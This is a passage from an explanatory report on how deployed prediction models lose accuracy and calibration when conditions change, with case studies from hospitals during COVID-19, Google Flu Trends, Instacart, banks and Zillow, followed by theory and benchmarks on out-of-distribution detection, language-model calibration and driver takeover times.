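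Calibration usually worsened first. For a system that predicted sepsis, the AUC was 0.80 before introduction, 0.79 in the first six months and 0.75 afterwards, while the calibration slope fell from 0.99 to 0.86 and then 0.69. A slope below the ideal of 1 means that the system is overconfident, with stated risks that are too extreme at both ends. If the slope were the only error, then at 0.69 a stated risk of 90% would correspond to a true risk of 82%, and a stated 1% to about 4%. The exception was a model that reads scans, which lost more in ranking (0.86 to 0.79) than the others did.

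Kopanitsa also recorded how often inputs were missing when each system made a prediction, and how late the data arrived. In all four systems, calibration was worse when more inputs were missing. Changes in patient demographics were only weakly and inconsistently associated with calibration. In the two acute-care systems, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes.

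A hospital can count missing inputs immediately, so the count could provide an early warning. But the evidence comes from one author at one organisation, and the systems are anonymous, so others cannot check the results against the products. Missing data and calibration could also both worsen because of a third change, such as a busier ward. Counting missing inputs would also not catch every failure. After the switch to ICD-10, for example, a hospital's records would have been complete, but the old model would have entered zeros.

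### What a comparison over time can establish

A before-and-after study can show how much worse a model performed in a later period, but not why. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) shows how easy it is to mistake the cause, using an imaginary sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the input data differ and reweight the training data to resemble the new patients, but performance barely improves. The model fails because the hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the right remedy is to recalibrate the measurements.

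Yang and colleagues kept the patients the same and removed only the codes, which makes their explanation for the neural network's decline convincing. They had no such test for the changes in sampling, so the reasons for the remaining decline are less certain.

### Slow and altered outcomes

A hospital can measure a model's calibration or AUC only after it learns what happened to its patients. In Kopanitsa's study, it took 3 to 14 days to confirm sepsis and 2 to 8 weeks to confirm the diagnoses that another system predicted. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months to find cancers that screening had missed. If a mammography model began to miss more cancers after an equipment change, it could continue for years before anyone knew how many it had missed.

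*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring an outcome that occurs sooner. For a model that predicts survival to 30 days, a hospital could check how well its scores predict survival to 5 days and treat a decline as a warning. This shortens the wait for results but can miss a change that affects only later deaths.

Treatment also distorts the outcomes used to judge a model. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) points out that clinicians act on a model's predictions to prevent the events it predicts. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk, and treatment prompted by its alerts prevents half of the expected cases. Only 20 patients fall ill, so the model appears to have doubled the true risk. If engineers then lower its scores to match, some future patients will get no alert and may miss treatment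 that could have prevented their illness.

Sepsis models can also have the opposite bias. Wong and colleagues counted sepsis only in patients who received antibiotics and had a body-fluid culture, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. The alert can therefore help create the record later used to confirm it, and a patient whom both the model and the staff overlook may never be counted as a missed case.

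## Studies of models during the COVID-19 pandemic

In early 2020, the pandemic changed the conditions in which many deployed models worked within a few weeks. Researchers can treat it as a natural experiment, an event they didn't control that exposed many systems to the same change at a known time. Unlike a planned experiment, it left few unaffected systems for comparison, because almost no hospital or business escaped the pandemic. Patients, customers, staff and record-keeping also changed at the same time.

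### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from Epic's sepsis model, which had missed most sepsis cases at Michigan before the pandemic. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, which the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes as the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. The researchers set the alert threshold at 6, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' records by the week of the first COVID-19 case.

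| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks before first case | 10,302 | 881 | 9% |
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The researchers caution that cancelled surgery and sicker remaining patients can explain the higher share of patients with alerts. Cancellations cannot explain all of it. If 3,525 patients who would never have triggered an alert had left and nothing else had changed, the share would have risen to 14% and alerts would have stayed at 953 a day. The additional 410 alerts a day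 must have come from sicker patients, from a change in what the model's inputs meant, or from both. The study cannot separate these explanations because it did not measure the model's accuracy.

Nurses at Michigan reported more alerts than they could manage, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* calls the alerts "spurious". The 24-hospital study, published four months after that letter and sharing an author with it, says only that a distribution shift could have contributed, which fits the evidence better.

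A simple monitor might have reacted a week or two before the hospital did. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6% until the week of the first case, then rose to 10.6% and then 15.2% over the next two weeks. The number of alerts was still normal in the first of those weeks because patient numbers were falling. However, figures from a single hospital vary more, and the smaller hospitals in the study showed no consistent pattern.

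Michigan could have had good reason to reduce the alerts even if every score was accurate. Under the rule for calling a human, an alert at a 6% risk is worthwhile if a missed case is at least 17 times as bad as a needless alert. If each needless alert is twice as bad because nurses are overstretched, the threshold should rise to 12%.

### What a fever meant

The sepsis alerts could have increased because more patients had fevers or because a fever had become a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis. Suppose a hospital normally has 100 patients with a fever, 20 of whom have bacterial sepsis. If the number with a fever rises to 300 and 60 of them have bacterial sepsis, fevers are more common but still as strong a sign of sepsis. A model that relies on fever will send three times as many alerts, each as likely to be correct as before.

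Now suppose the 200 extra patients have COVID-19, and only four of them also have bacterial sepsis. The hospital again has 300 patients with a fever, but only 24 of them, or 8%, have bacterial sepsis. A fever is now weaker evidence of sepsis, but the model sends the same alerts as in the first case. Detecting the difference would take blood cultures or staff who know that a new virus is spreading.

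Epic's model uses many inputs besides fever, so the real change was less clear-cut. COVID-19 can also cause sepsis. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had designed their responses mainly for bacterial sepsis, so even an accurate alert might have prompted unsuitable treatment.

### A cancer model that sent fewer prompts

In January 2019, cancer clinics in the University of Pennsylvania's health system began using a model that predicts an outpatient's risk of dying within 180 days. A predicted risk of 10% or more prompts the clinician to consider discussing the patient's wishes for future care. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined the model's predictions for 237,336 appointments. From June to December 2020, the model rated 28% of appointments as high-risk, compared with about 35% before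 the pandemic, although the overall death rate was similar. The share of deaths it missed rose from 41% to 57.5%.

Missing laboratory tests were one likely cause. The share of appointments with no earlier test on record rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. In the later period, the average predicted risk was 1.5% for appointments without tests and 14.0% for those with them. Some of that gap reflects a real difference in risk, because healthier patients need fewer tests. But skipping a test because of a lockdown does not make a patient healthier, so a missing test became a less reliable sign of low risk.

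At those averages, the additional appointments without tests would lower the mean predicted risk by about 0.8 percentage points (6.4% of appointments times a gap of 12.5 points). The mean fell by 2.2 points, from 13.2% to 11.0%, so missing tests explain only about a third of the drop. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences in patients' health may also have contributed.

The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), adds that calibration and overall discrimination did not decline markedly. The algorithm can still miss many more deaths, because a small drop in all the scores can push many patients below the 10% threshold. A new scanner can have the same effect in breast screening.

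Researchers found the missed deaths by comparing old scores with later death records. A clinician who receives too few prompts has little reason to notice that any are missing, whereas Michigan's nurses had complained about the sepsis model because it interrupted them too often.

### Stable rankings among veterans

A much larger study found that a model's ranking of patients stayed accurate while its alerts became less reliable. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than 5 million patients to predict hospitalisation or death within 90 days. The researchers applied the same formula, built on 2016 data, to patients from each year between 2016 and 2020.

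The AUC stayed stable, but among patients in the top tenth of risk, the share who were later hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Nearly all of this decline came from a fall in the rate among all patients, from 3.8% to 3.0%. Both rates dropped by a little over a fifth, and the top tenth included about 48% of cases at both the start and the end. Fewer hospitalisations do not necessarily mean that veterans were healthier, since people may have avoided hospitals during the pandemic. Predicted risks also became inaccurate for the highest-risk groups, where they matter most.

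Counting alerts would not have revealed this change, because the system ranks patients against each other and so always places the same share of them in the top tenth. Michigan's system, by contrast, used a fixed threshold, so a change in patients produced a visible surge of alerts.

A quality measure based on the veterans' scores barely changed either. The share of high-risk veterans who had a palliative care visit was 2.9% in 2018 and 2.8% in 2020. Among those who had a visit, the share who were not hospitalised and did not die within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%.

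### Monitoring the inputs

Hospitals can also look for changes in the data a model receives, without waiting for outcomes. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, built a research model that predicted which emergency patients a hospital in Southampton, England, would admit. Its AUC fell from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during it. In the first few weeks the AUC showed no significant decline, although fewer patients were walking in and a larger share needed admission. Monitoring the inputs would have raised an alarm sooner, but the model was still working about as well as before at that point.

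Another common measure, average precision, improved in Southampton. When more patients need admission, more of a model's predictions of admission are correct, even if the model has become worse at distinguishing those patients from the rest.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested drift detectors on chest X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged. It concludes that tracking a model's performance is a poor way to detect changes in the data, and that detection depends heavily on the number of images. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports that a monitor at seven Toronto hospitals detected changes in the data without needing outcome data. Retraining the model when the monitor raised an alarm significantly improved its performance during the pandemic.

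### Google Flu Trends in an earlier pandemic

Google had a similar problem in 2009 with Flu Trends, a service it had launched in November 2008. Flu Trends estimated the share of American doctors' visits that were for flu-like illness, using the volume of about 40 search queries that had tracked official figures in earlier years. Its estimates appeared one to two weeks before the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

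The H1N1 "swine flu" virus arrived in spring, outside the usual flu season. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, found that the correlation between Google Flu Trends estimates and official figures fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 in the first wave. Searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia made up 48% of the model's search volume, and people made fewer of them than they had at similar flu levels in the past. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed the official figures closely.

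In the second wave the correlation recovered to 0.92, but the typical error was nearly four times its level before the pandemic. The estimates rose and fell at the right times but were much too low. Correlation does not measure this kind of error, just as AUC does not measure whether predicted risks are accurate. The official figures were also an inconsistent standard, because people with mild symptoms seem to have visited doctors more readily in the first wave.

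Comparing the model's estimates with the CDC's figures could have revealed the error within weeks. Google released a new model on 24 September 2009, as part of a planned annual update. The new model's correlation with the first wave was 0.95, but Google had included that wave in its training data. Its correlation of 0.99 in the second wave is better evidence, since most of that wave came after the training period.

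Cook and colleagues wrote that the update, which retrained Flu Trends on data from the 2009 pandemic, when people's searches had changed, gave them more confidence in future estimates. In the 2012–13 season, however, Flu Trends considerably overestimated flu and placed the peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, reports that news coverage may have prompted extra searches. Finlayson and colleagues cite an analysis that instead attributes the error to the model's excessive reliance on seasonal patterns. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*.

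### Empty shelves at Instacart

Instacart's customers order groceries online, and its shoppers collect them from local stores. A model estimates the probability that each item is in stock, and when the estimate is low, the app suggests choosing a replacement. This is a form of self-triggered escalation, and it depends on the estimate falling when an item is probably out of stock.

In March 2020, customers began stockpiling goods such as toilet paper and eggs, and the availability scores from Instacart's model did not fall far enough. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reports that a metric used to evaluate the model dropped from 93% to 61%, which alerted the engineers. He describes the metric both as a measure of items found and as a measure of correct predictions, so its exact definition is unclear. But Instacart confirms that the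 gap between predicted and actual availability widened, and that cancellations due to missing items rose sharply.

A monitoring system alerted Instacart's engineers using data from shoppers, who marked each item as found or not found. Instacart, unlike most hospitals, therefore learned the outcome of a prediction almost as soon as a shopper collected the order.

Instacart cut the model's training data from several weeks to at most ten days, which made the data more relevant but gave the model fewer examples. It also recalculated the scores every hour instead of every three. By June the metric had recovered to about 85%. Instacart later described a faster remedy that doesn't require retraining the model. It adjusts the minimum in-stock probability at which customers can order an item. A higher threshold hides some items that are in stock, but it reduces failed orders while the model adapts.

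### Banks' models

The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) is broader but much less detailed. In an August 2020 survey of 26 banks, which held around 88% of UK bank assets, nine (about 35%) said the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse. The banks reported only whether effects were small or large, so the survey provides no error rates. It also doesn't show whether staff or monitors noticed the problems first.

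*The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020), a fuller account of the survey, suggests that rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance were likely causes. It adds that traditional models also needed recalibration. Unemployment changes a model's inputs. Forbearance, which lets a borrower postpone payments, can also change what those inputs mean, because a borrower in serious difficulty may have no missed payments on record.

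The other 17 banks' models may not have been sound either. Loans can take many months to go bad, and forbearance delays the evidence further, so some banks may not have known by August how well their credit models were working.

### The dispute over Zillow

Zillow, an American property website, also bought and resold houses, using an algorithm to help set its offers. In November 2021 it announced that it would close this business, and it wrote down the value of its unsold houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it expected to recover. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had proved far less predictable than the company had anticipated. On this account, the pandemic housing market was a novel condition in which the company's forecasts were unreliable.

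Critics put more blame on management. Press reports and shareholders who sued the company alleged that Zillow had raised its offers above the algorithm's prices to buy more houses and catch up with its rival Opendoor. Opendoor kept buying in the same market, which suggests that market conditions alone did not force Zillow out. Two weeks before it announced the closure, Zillow had given a different reason for pausing purchases, a backlog of renovations.

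Both explanations could be partly right, since managers may have added to forecasts that were already too high. Separating the two would require knowing the algorithm's original price for each house, the offer Zillow made and the sale price. If the original prices were reasonable, the losses came from a business decision, and a better confidence score would not have prevented them.

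## Theory and laboratory tests: why confidence stays high on unfamiliar inputs

The hospital and business models in the last two sections often kept producing ordinary-looking scores after conditions had changed. Theory can show when this is unavoidable and when a better design could prevent it. In laboratory tests, researchers can change only the inputs and measure how far a model's confidence departs from its accuracy.

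### What softmax compares

A neural-network classifier gives each known class a raw score, then usually converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. If f₁ to f_K are the scores of the K classes, the probability of class k is

p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + e^(f₂) + … + e^(f_K)).

With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap g between the scores, and equals 1/(1 + e^(−g)). Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs scores an image 5 for cat and 3 for dog. The gap is 2, so its confidence in "cat" is 0.88. If it scores another image −5 for cat and −7 for dog, neither class fits well, but the gap is still 2 and the confidence is still 0.88.

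Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, with no share for "none of these". In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier, which may label an airplane as a cat or a dog with high confidence if the image contains a feature that happens to separate the two classes.

### Confidence far from the training data

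Confidence can even rise as an input becomes less like the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), common components that turn negative values into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.

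Multiplying all the values in an input by a larger and larger factor moves the input from region to region until it enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each class score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the leading scores grows roughly in proportion to the factor. If the gap is 2, a two-class network has a confidence of 0.88. Five times as far out, the gap is about 10 and the confidence is 0.99995, even though the input is less familiar. The proof covers almost every direction, provided that no two classes' scores change in exactly the same way within a region.

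Temperature scaling does not solve this problem. Dividing all the scores by 2 halves the gap, but moving twice as far out restores it. The problem depends on the type of network, however. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data.

The theorem does not apply directly to camera images, because pixel values have a maximum. When the researchers scaled up random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident, the typical scaling factor ranged from 1.5 to 28.1, and most of the results were no longer valid images, so they also tested the networks on ordinary pictures of things the networks had not learned to recognise. A network trained to recognise ten types of animal and vehicle had an average confidence of 0.95 on new pictures of those types and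 0.80 on photographs of house numbers. This drop was too small to identify unfamiliar pictures reliably. A cut-off that accepted 95% of the familiar pictures also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

Training the network to give low confidence on noise cut its average confidence on house numbers to 0.26. But the average stayed at 0.76 on pictures of other everyday objects and animals, which most resembled its training data.

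### Changes that the inputs cannot reveal

Better designs may reduce overconfidence on strange inputs, but no design can detect every change in how familiar inputs relate to outcomes. Suppose a lender's applicants look the same in June as they did in January, but a recession has doubled the share who will default. In the notation used earlier, p(x) is unchanged and p(y | x) is different. The lender's model calculates its confidence from x alone, and monitors that measure distance from the training data or disagreement among several models also use only x. Because p(x) is unchanged, these scores have the same distribution in both months, and no threshold can separate June from January.

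Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, illustrates this with 1.37 million real loans made between 2008 and 2018. He trained a simple model on the 2008 loans and ran four monitors on its inputs and outputs. When he reversed the recorded outcomes of up to 25% of the loans in a year, none of the monitors' readings changed. The monitors never used the outcomes, so their readings could not have changed, and the result confirms the logic but is not a separate discovery.

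On the unaltered loans, two of the four monitors were already over their thresholds in 2009, and all four were over from 2012 to 2018. Borrowers and lending standards really had changed, but a lender cannot tell from an alarm that sounds for years when the model has become unsafe to use. A lender would normally retrain its model in that time, so the alarms lasted longer in the test than they would in practice.

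A model's accuracy after a change in the inputs cannot generally be determined by a monitor, even one that correctly detects the change. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that, without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be determined only if the available information and assumptions leave just one possible p(y | x). In the earlier fever example, the readings were identical whether or not the extra patients had COVID-19, so any method that estimated accuracy correctly from the readings in one case would be wrong in the other.

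This limit depends on which inputs are recorded. If the hospital adds a test for the new virus, part of the change in meaning shows up in the data. It is probably also rare for meaning to change while the inputs stay the same. The switch in hospital diagnosis codes, for example, also changed how often each code appeared. When the inputs give no such clue, a monitor needs data on outcomes to detect the change.

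In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink (2026) pooled a model's estimates of its own errors over many cases. The pooled estimates identified corrupted images with an AUC of 0.955, but when Sanderink left the images alone and changed only their correct labels, the AUC was exactly 0.5, which is chance.

The same approach scored about 0.55 at identifying bad days for a model that ranked up to 100 American stocks. The low score may be partly due to the small number of stocks and their tendency to move together. An index based on how well the model's past rankings had turned out scored 0.721. But a simulated trading strategy that paused trading when the index was low had a lower risk-adjusted return than one that never paused (1.88 compared with 2.73), and its worst loss in a crisis was only slightly smaller.

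### What the main remedies measure

Engineers have several alternatives to a single softmax score. Each measures something different, and each can fail to register an unfamiliar input.

| Method | What it measures | When it misses an unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax-based detector | How clearly one known class beats the others | The input has features typical of one class |
| Ensemble | Disagreement among separately trained networks | All the networks make the same mistake |
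| Bayesian method | Disagreement among model settings that fit the training data | The plausible settings agree |
| Feature distance | Distance from training examples in the network's internal representation | The network never learned the features that set the input apart |
| Generative model | How probable the input is under a model of the training data | The model gives the input a high probability |

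An ensemble usually averages networks that started from different random settings but learned from the same data. The networks can agree and still all be wrong for the same reason, as two iced Pitot probes can.

Bayesian methods separate uncertainty caused by ambiguous data from uncertainty caused by a lack of data. They measure the first as the average uncertainty within plausible settings of the model, and the second as the disagreement between those settings. Li and colleagues object that with unlimited training data only one setting would remain plausible, so the disagreement would vanish even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In their experiment, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training data grew, but they applied the Bayesian method only to the network's last layer. The objection is weaker for a more flexible model, in which many settings could agree on all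 the familiar data and still differ elsewhere.

How far a new input lies from familiar ones in a network's feature space depends on which distinctions the network was trained to make. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped, and a standard distance measure separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUC of only 0.537.

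A generative model estimates p(x) directly, which seems closer to what a detector needs but isn't enough to tell whether an input is unfamiliar. That also depends on how likely the input would be under the unfamiliar conditions, which nobody knows in advance. Li and colleagues improved detection by making a generative model fit the familiar data less well.

Developers can also give the classifier an extra class for everything else. The researchers did this with a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. An extra class also has to lead to a safe response. Uber's software in Tempe had an "other" label but treated objects given that label as stationary.

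### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that these shortcomings share a cause. A detector is supposed to determine whether an input comes from a different distribution, but a softmax score measures doubt about which known label to choose, and a feature distance measures whether the network's internal representation is unusual. Neither is a measure of unfamiliarity, so the researchers expect that no adjustment to the scores will fix the problem.

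Their experiments support this. They tested 14 image classifiers with cut-offs that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, detectors based on the classifiers' scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. The detectors also had difficulty distinguishing unfamiliar images from familiar ones that showed several objects and so had more than one reasonable label.

Detection improved slowly as models grew. To estimate the best possible result, the researchers trained a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even with features from the largest model, the classifier's AUC fell more than 0.05 short of perfect on a difficult set. The researchers call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little too strong because their classifier was linear and a more flexible one might find differences that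 it missed.

The argument matters less for a system that only has to call a human when it is likely to be wrong, whatever the reason. Calling for help with a familiar but ambiguous image may be correct, even though a benchmark counts it as a false alarm. An unfamiliar image that the system labels correctly needs no call. The damaging cases are confident errors on unfamiliar inputs, which Li and colleagues show are common when the right answer is not among the known classes.

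### When detection is learnable

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask more generally whether any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if an algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that its type of model can achieve as the number of familiar examples grows. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data that the problem allows.

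They proved that this is impossible under several conditions. One is when familiar and unfamiliar data overlap, because no detector can reliably sort an input that could equally well be either. Detection can also be unlearnable without overlap. The longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), shows that for standard fully connected networks with non-overlapping data, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee is probably of little practical use.

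The theory also shows that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones differ clearly in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should design different detectors for different situations and not expect one to work everywhere. The experiments by Li and colleagues fit this conclusion, since the features that best exposed one set of unfamiliar images made a detector worse at finding others.

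*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that whether a detector can learn to flag unfamiliar inputs can depend on how far they lie from familiar ones. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs merely do not overlap, a finite sample is not enough to determine which kind fills the gaps between training examples. If unfamiliar inputs always lie at least some fixed distance from familiar ones, a detector can safely accept anything within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. With enough examples, it will rarely flag a familiar input.

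It therefore matters in practice how far dangerous new inputs lie from the training data, because theory is least reassuring about unfamiliar situations that closely resemble familiar ones. Random noise and house numbers are far from pictures of animals, but a pedestrian pushing a bicycle has much in common with both pedestrians and cyclists.

### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of confidence estimates under distribution shift. They trained classifiers on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and tested them on images with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of severity. They also tested text classifiers and models that predict clicks on advertisements. They simulated change in the advertising data by randomly replacing some of the categories describing each case.

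The table shows expected calibration error. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the distorted versions exceeded. "Dropout" means running one network many times with random parts switched off and averaging the results.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Advertisements, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
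| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |

Every method became less reliable as the distortion increased. Ensembles stayed the most reliable on images, and five networks provided most of the benefit of ten. Doubling the width of a single network did not help, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone. On the advertising data, ensembles were no better calibrated than plain softmax, and temperature scaling was worse.

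Even the ensembles' overconfidence could be large enough to prevent a call for help. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.95, a system calls for help when its estimated chance of error exceeds 5%. If its confidence is 0.11 too high, as an ensemble's might be on a badly distorted image, it will not call until the true chance of error exceeds 16%.

In a test that came closer to real novelty, the researchers trained models to identify ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then ran them on a mix of sequences from those classes and 60 others. Among predictions made with at least 90% confidence, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time.

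### Newer image classifiers

*Beyond Overconfidence* reports that current models had lower calibration error under one real-world shift than on familiar images, while older models had higher error under the shift. On ImageNet-A, a collection of especially difficult photographs, the current models became only slightly more overconfident.

A model's calibration error can fall after a shift even if its confidence does not change, because the newer models tend to start out underconfident. Suppose a model has an average confidence of 0.75 and is right 85% of the time. If a shift reduces its accuracy to 75% and its average confidence stays at 0.75, the two now match. A better test is whether confidence falls on the images that the model gets wrong.

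Pretraining probably also helps. Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers adapted from foundation models, which developers first train on very large general datasets, were better calibrated on changed images than classifiers trained from scratch. They attribute the improvement to pretraining, not model size. A likely reason is that fewer inputs are unfamiliar to a model with broader training. That would make novel conditions rarer without making the model any better at recognising the ones that remain.

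### Language models and hard questions

A language model also uses softmax, but to choose among words and word fragments, so it can write "I don't know" or state a probability. Whether it does so at the right times depends largely on its training. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that commercial models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave more nuanced estimates.

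Greater accuracy does not guarantee better calibration. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading models how confident they were in their answers and computed their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its true chance of being right. For example, a model that always states 100% confidence and is right 70% of the time scores 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 scored by flipping a coin between two answers and always stating 50%.

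Very hard questions are a severe test of calibration because a model's confidence has to fall as far as its accuracy does. If a model's average confidence is 90% but it answers only half the questions correctly, its calibration error is at least 0.40. As models improve at a given set of questions, their largest possible overconfidence shrinks, so a lower calibration error may reflect better answers rather than better confidence estimates.

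*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) observes that researchers often introduce models and benchmarks without measuring calibration. The available tests suggest that calibration transfers poorly to new material. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), raw word probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.14 on mathematics problems when the language changed. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state better-calibrated confidence on mathematics problems, then tested them on other subjects, including difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark. The training helped, but calibration on the new subjects remained difficult.

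### What laboratory shifts leave out

Most distortion benchmarks alter the inputs but keep the correct answer the same and within the list of known classes. For example, a blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat. These benchmarks don't test changes in what the inputs mean, which Sanderink had to create by relabeling images. A method can therefore do very well on these benchmarks and still be unable to detect a change like the 2020 shift in what a fever meant.

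Benchmarks for detectors may also be too easy. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work as well as they do partly because the test data have helpful properties, and they note that many popular benchmarks keep familiar and unfamiliar data well apart. Researchers choose the unfamiliar images, so they can include only kinds of novelty they have thought of.

Another difference is how rare unfamiliar inputs are. The AUC does not depend on this, but the usefulness of an alarm does. A cut-off that accepts 95% of familiar inputs raises false alarms on the other 5%, five times the rate of the monitor in the earlier example of rare dangers.

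Laboratory tests can also underestimate what a deployed system could detect. Most of these experiments use single images, whereas a car records the same object many times in a few seconds. If the object's label changes, its position jumps or the sensors disagree, the system can detect a problem that a single image would not reveal.

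## Experiments on people asked to take over

Even if a system detects that it is in trouble, it still depends on the person it calls to respond correctly. In the rule for calling a human, h is the chance that this person responds wrongly, and the values of h in the examples so far were assumptions. Experiments with drivers and pilots show what makes a wrong response more likely, although many measure how fast people respond rather than how well.

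### How quickly drivers respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time runs from the car's request that the driver take over, or from the appearance of a hazard if the car makes no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The studies reported 520 mean takeover times for different conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

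The table shows differences between pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Condition | Compared with | Change in mean takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| More time before the hazard or system limit | Less time | +1.35 |
| Holding a device | Not holding one | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand | Alert, with no other task | +1.19 |
| Other traffic | No traffic | +0.49 |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | No other task | +0.29 |
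| Takeover request | No request | −0.58 |
| Second takeover | First takeover | −1.00 |
| Request by sound or vibration | Visual request only | −1.41 |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each. If the sound or vibration figure holds on real roads, Tesla's removal of the chime from its "FSD Degraded" alert could matter, because a car at 70 mph travels about 145 feet in 1.41 seconds. Tesla requires drivers to watch the road, and the delay should be smaller for those who already are.

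Drivers who get less warning respond sooner. Drivers with more time use some of it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. Those with very little sometimes brake or steer dangerously hard, so a fast takeover can be a sign of danger. Average response times also leave out drivers who never responded, which makes people look more reliable than they are.

### Touching the controls and understanding the road

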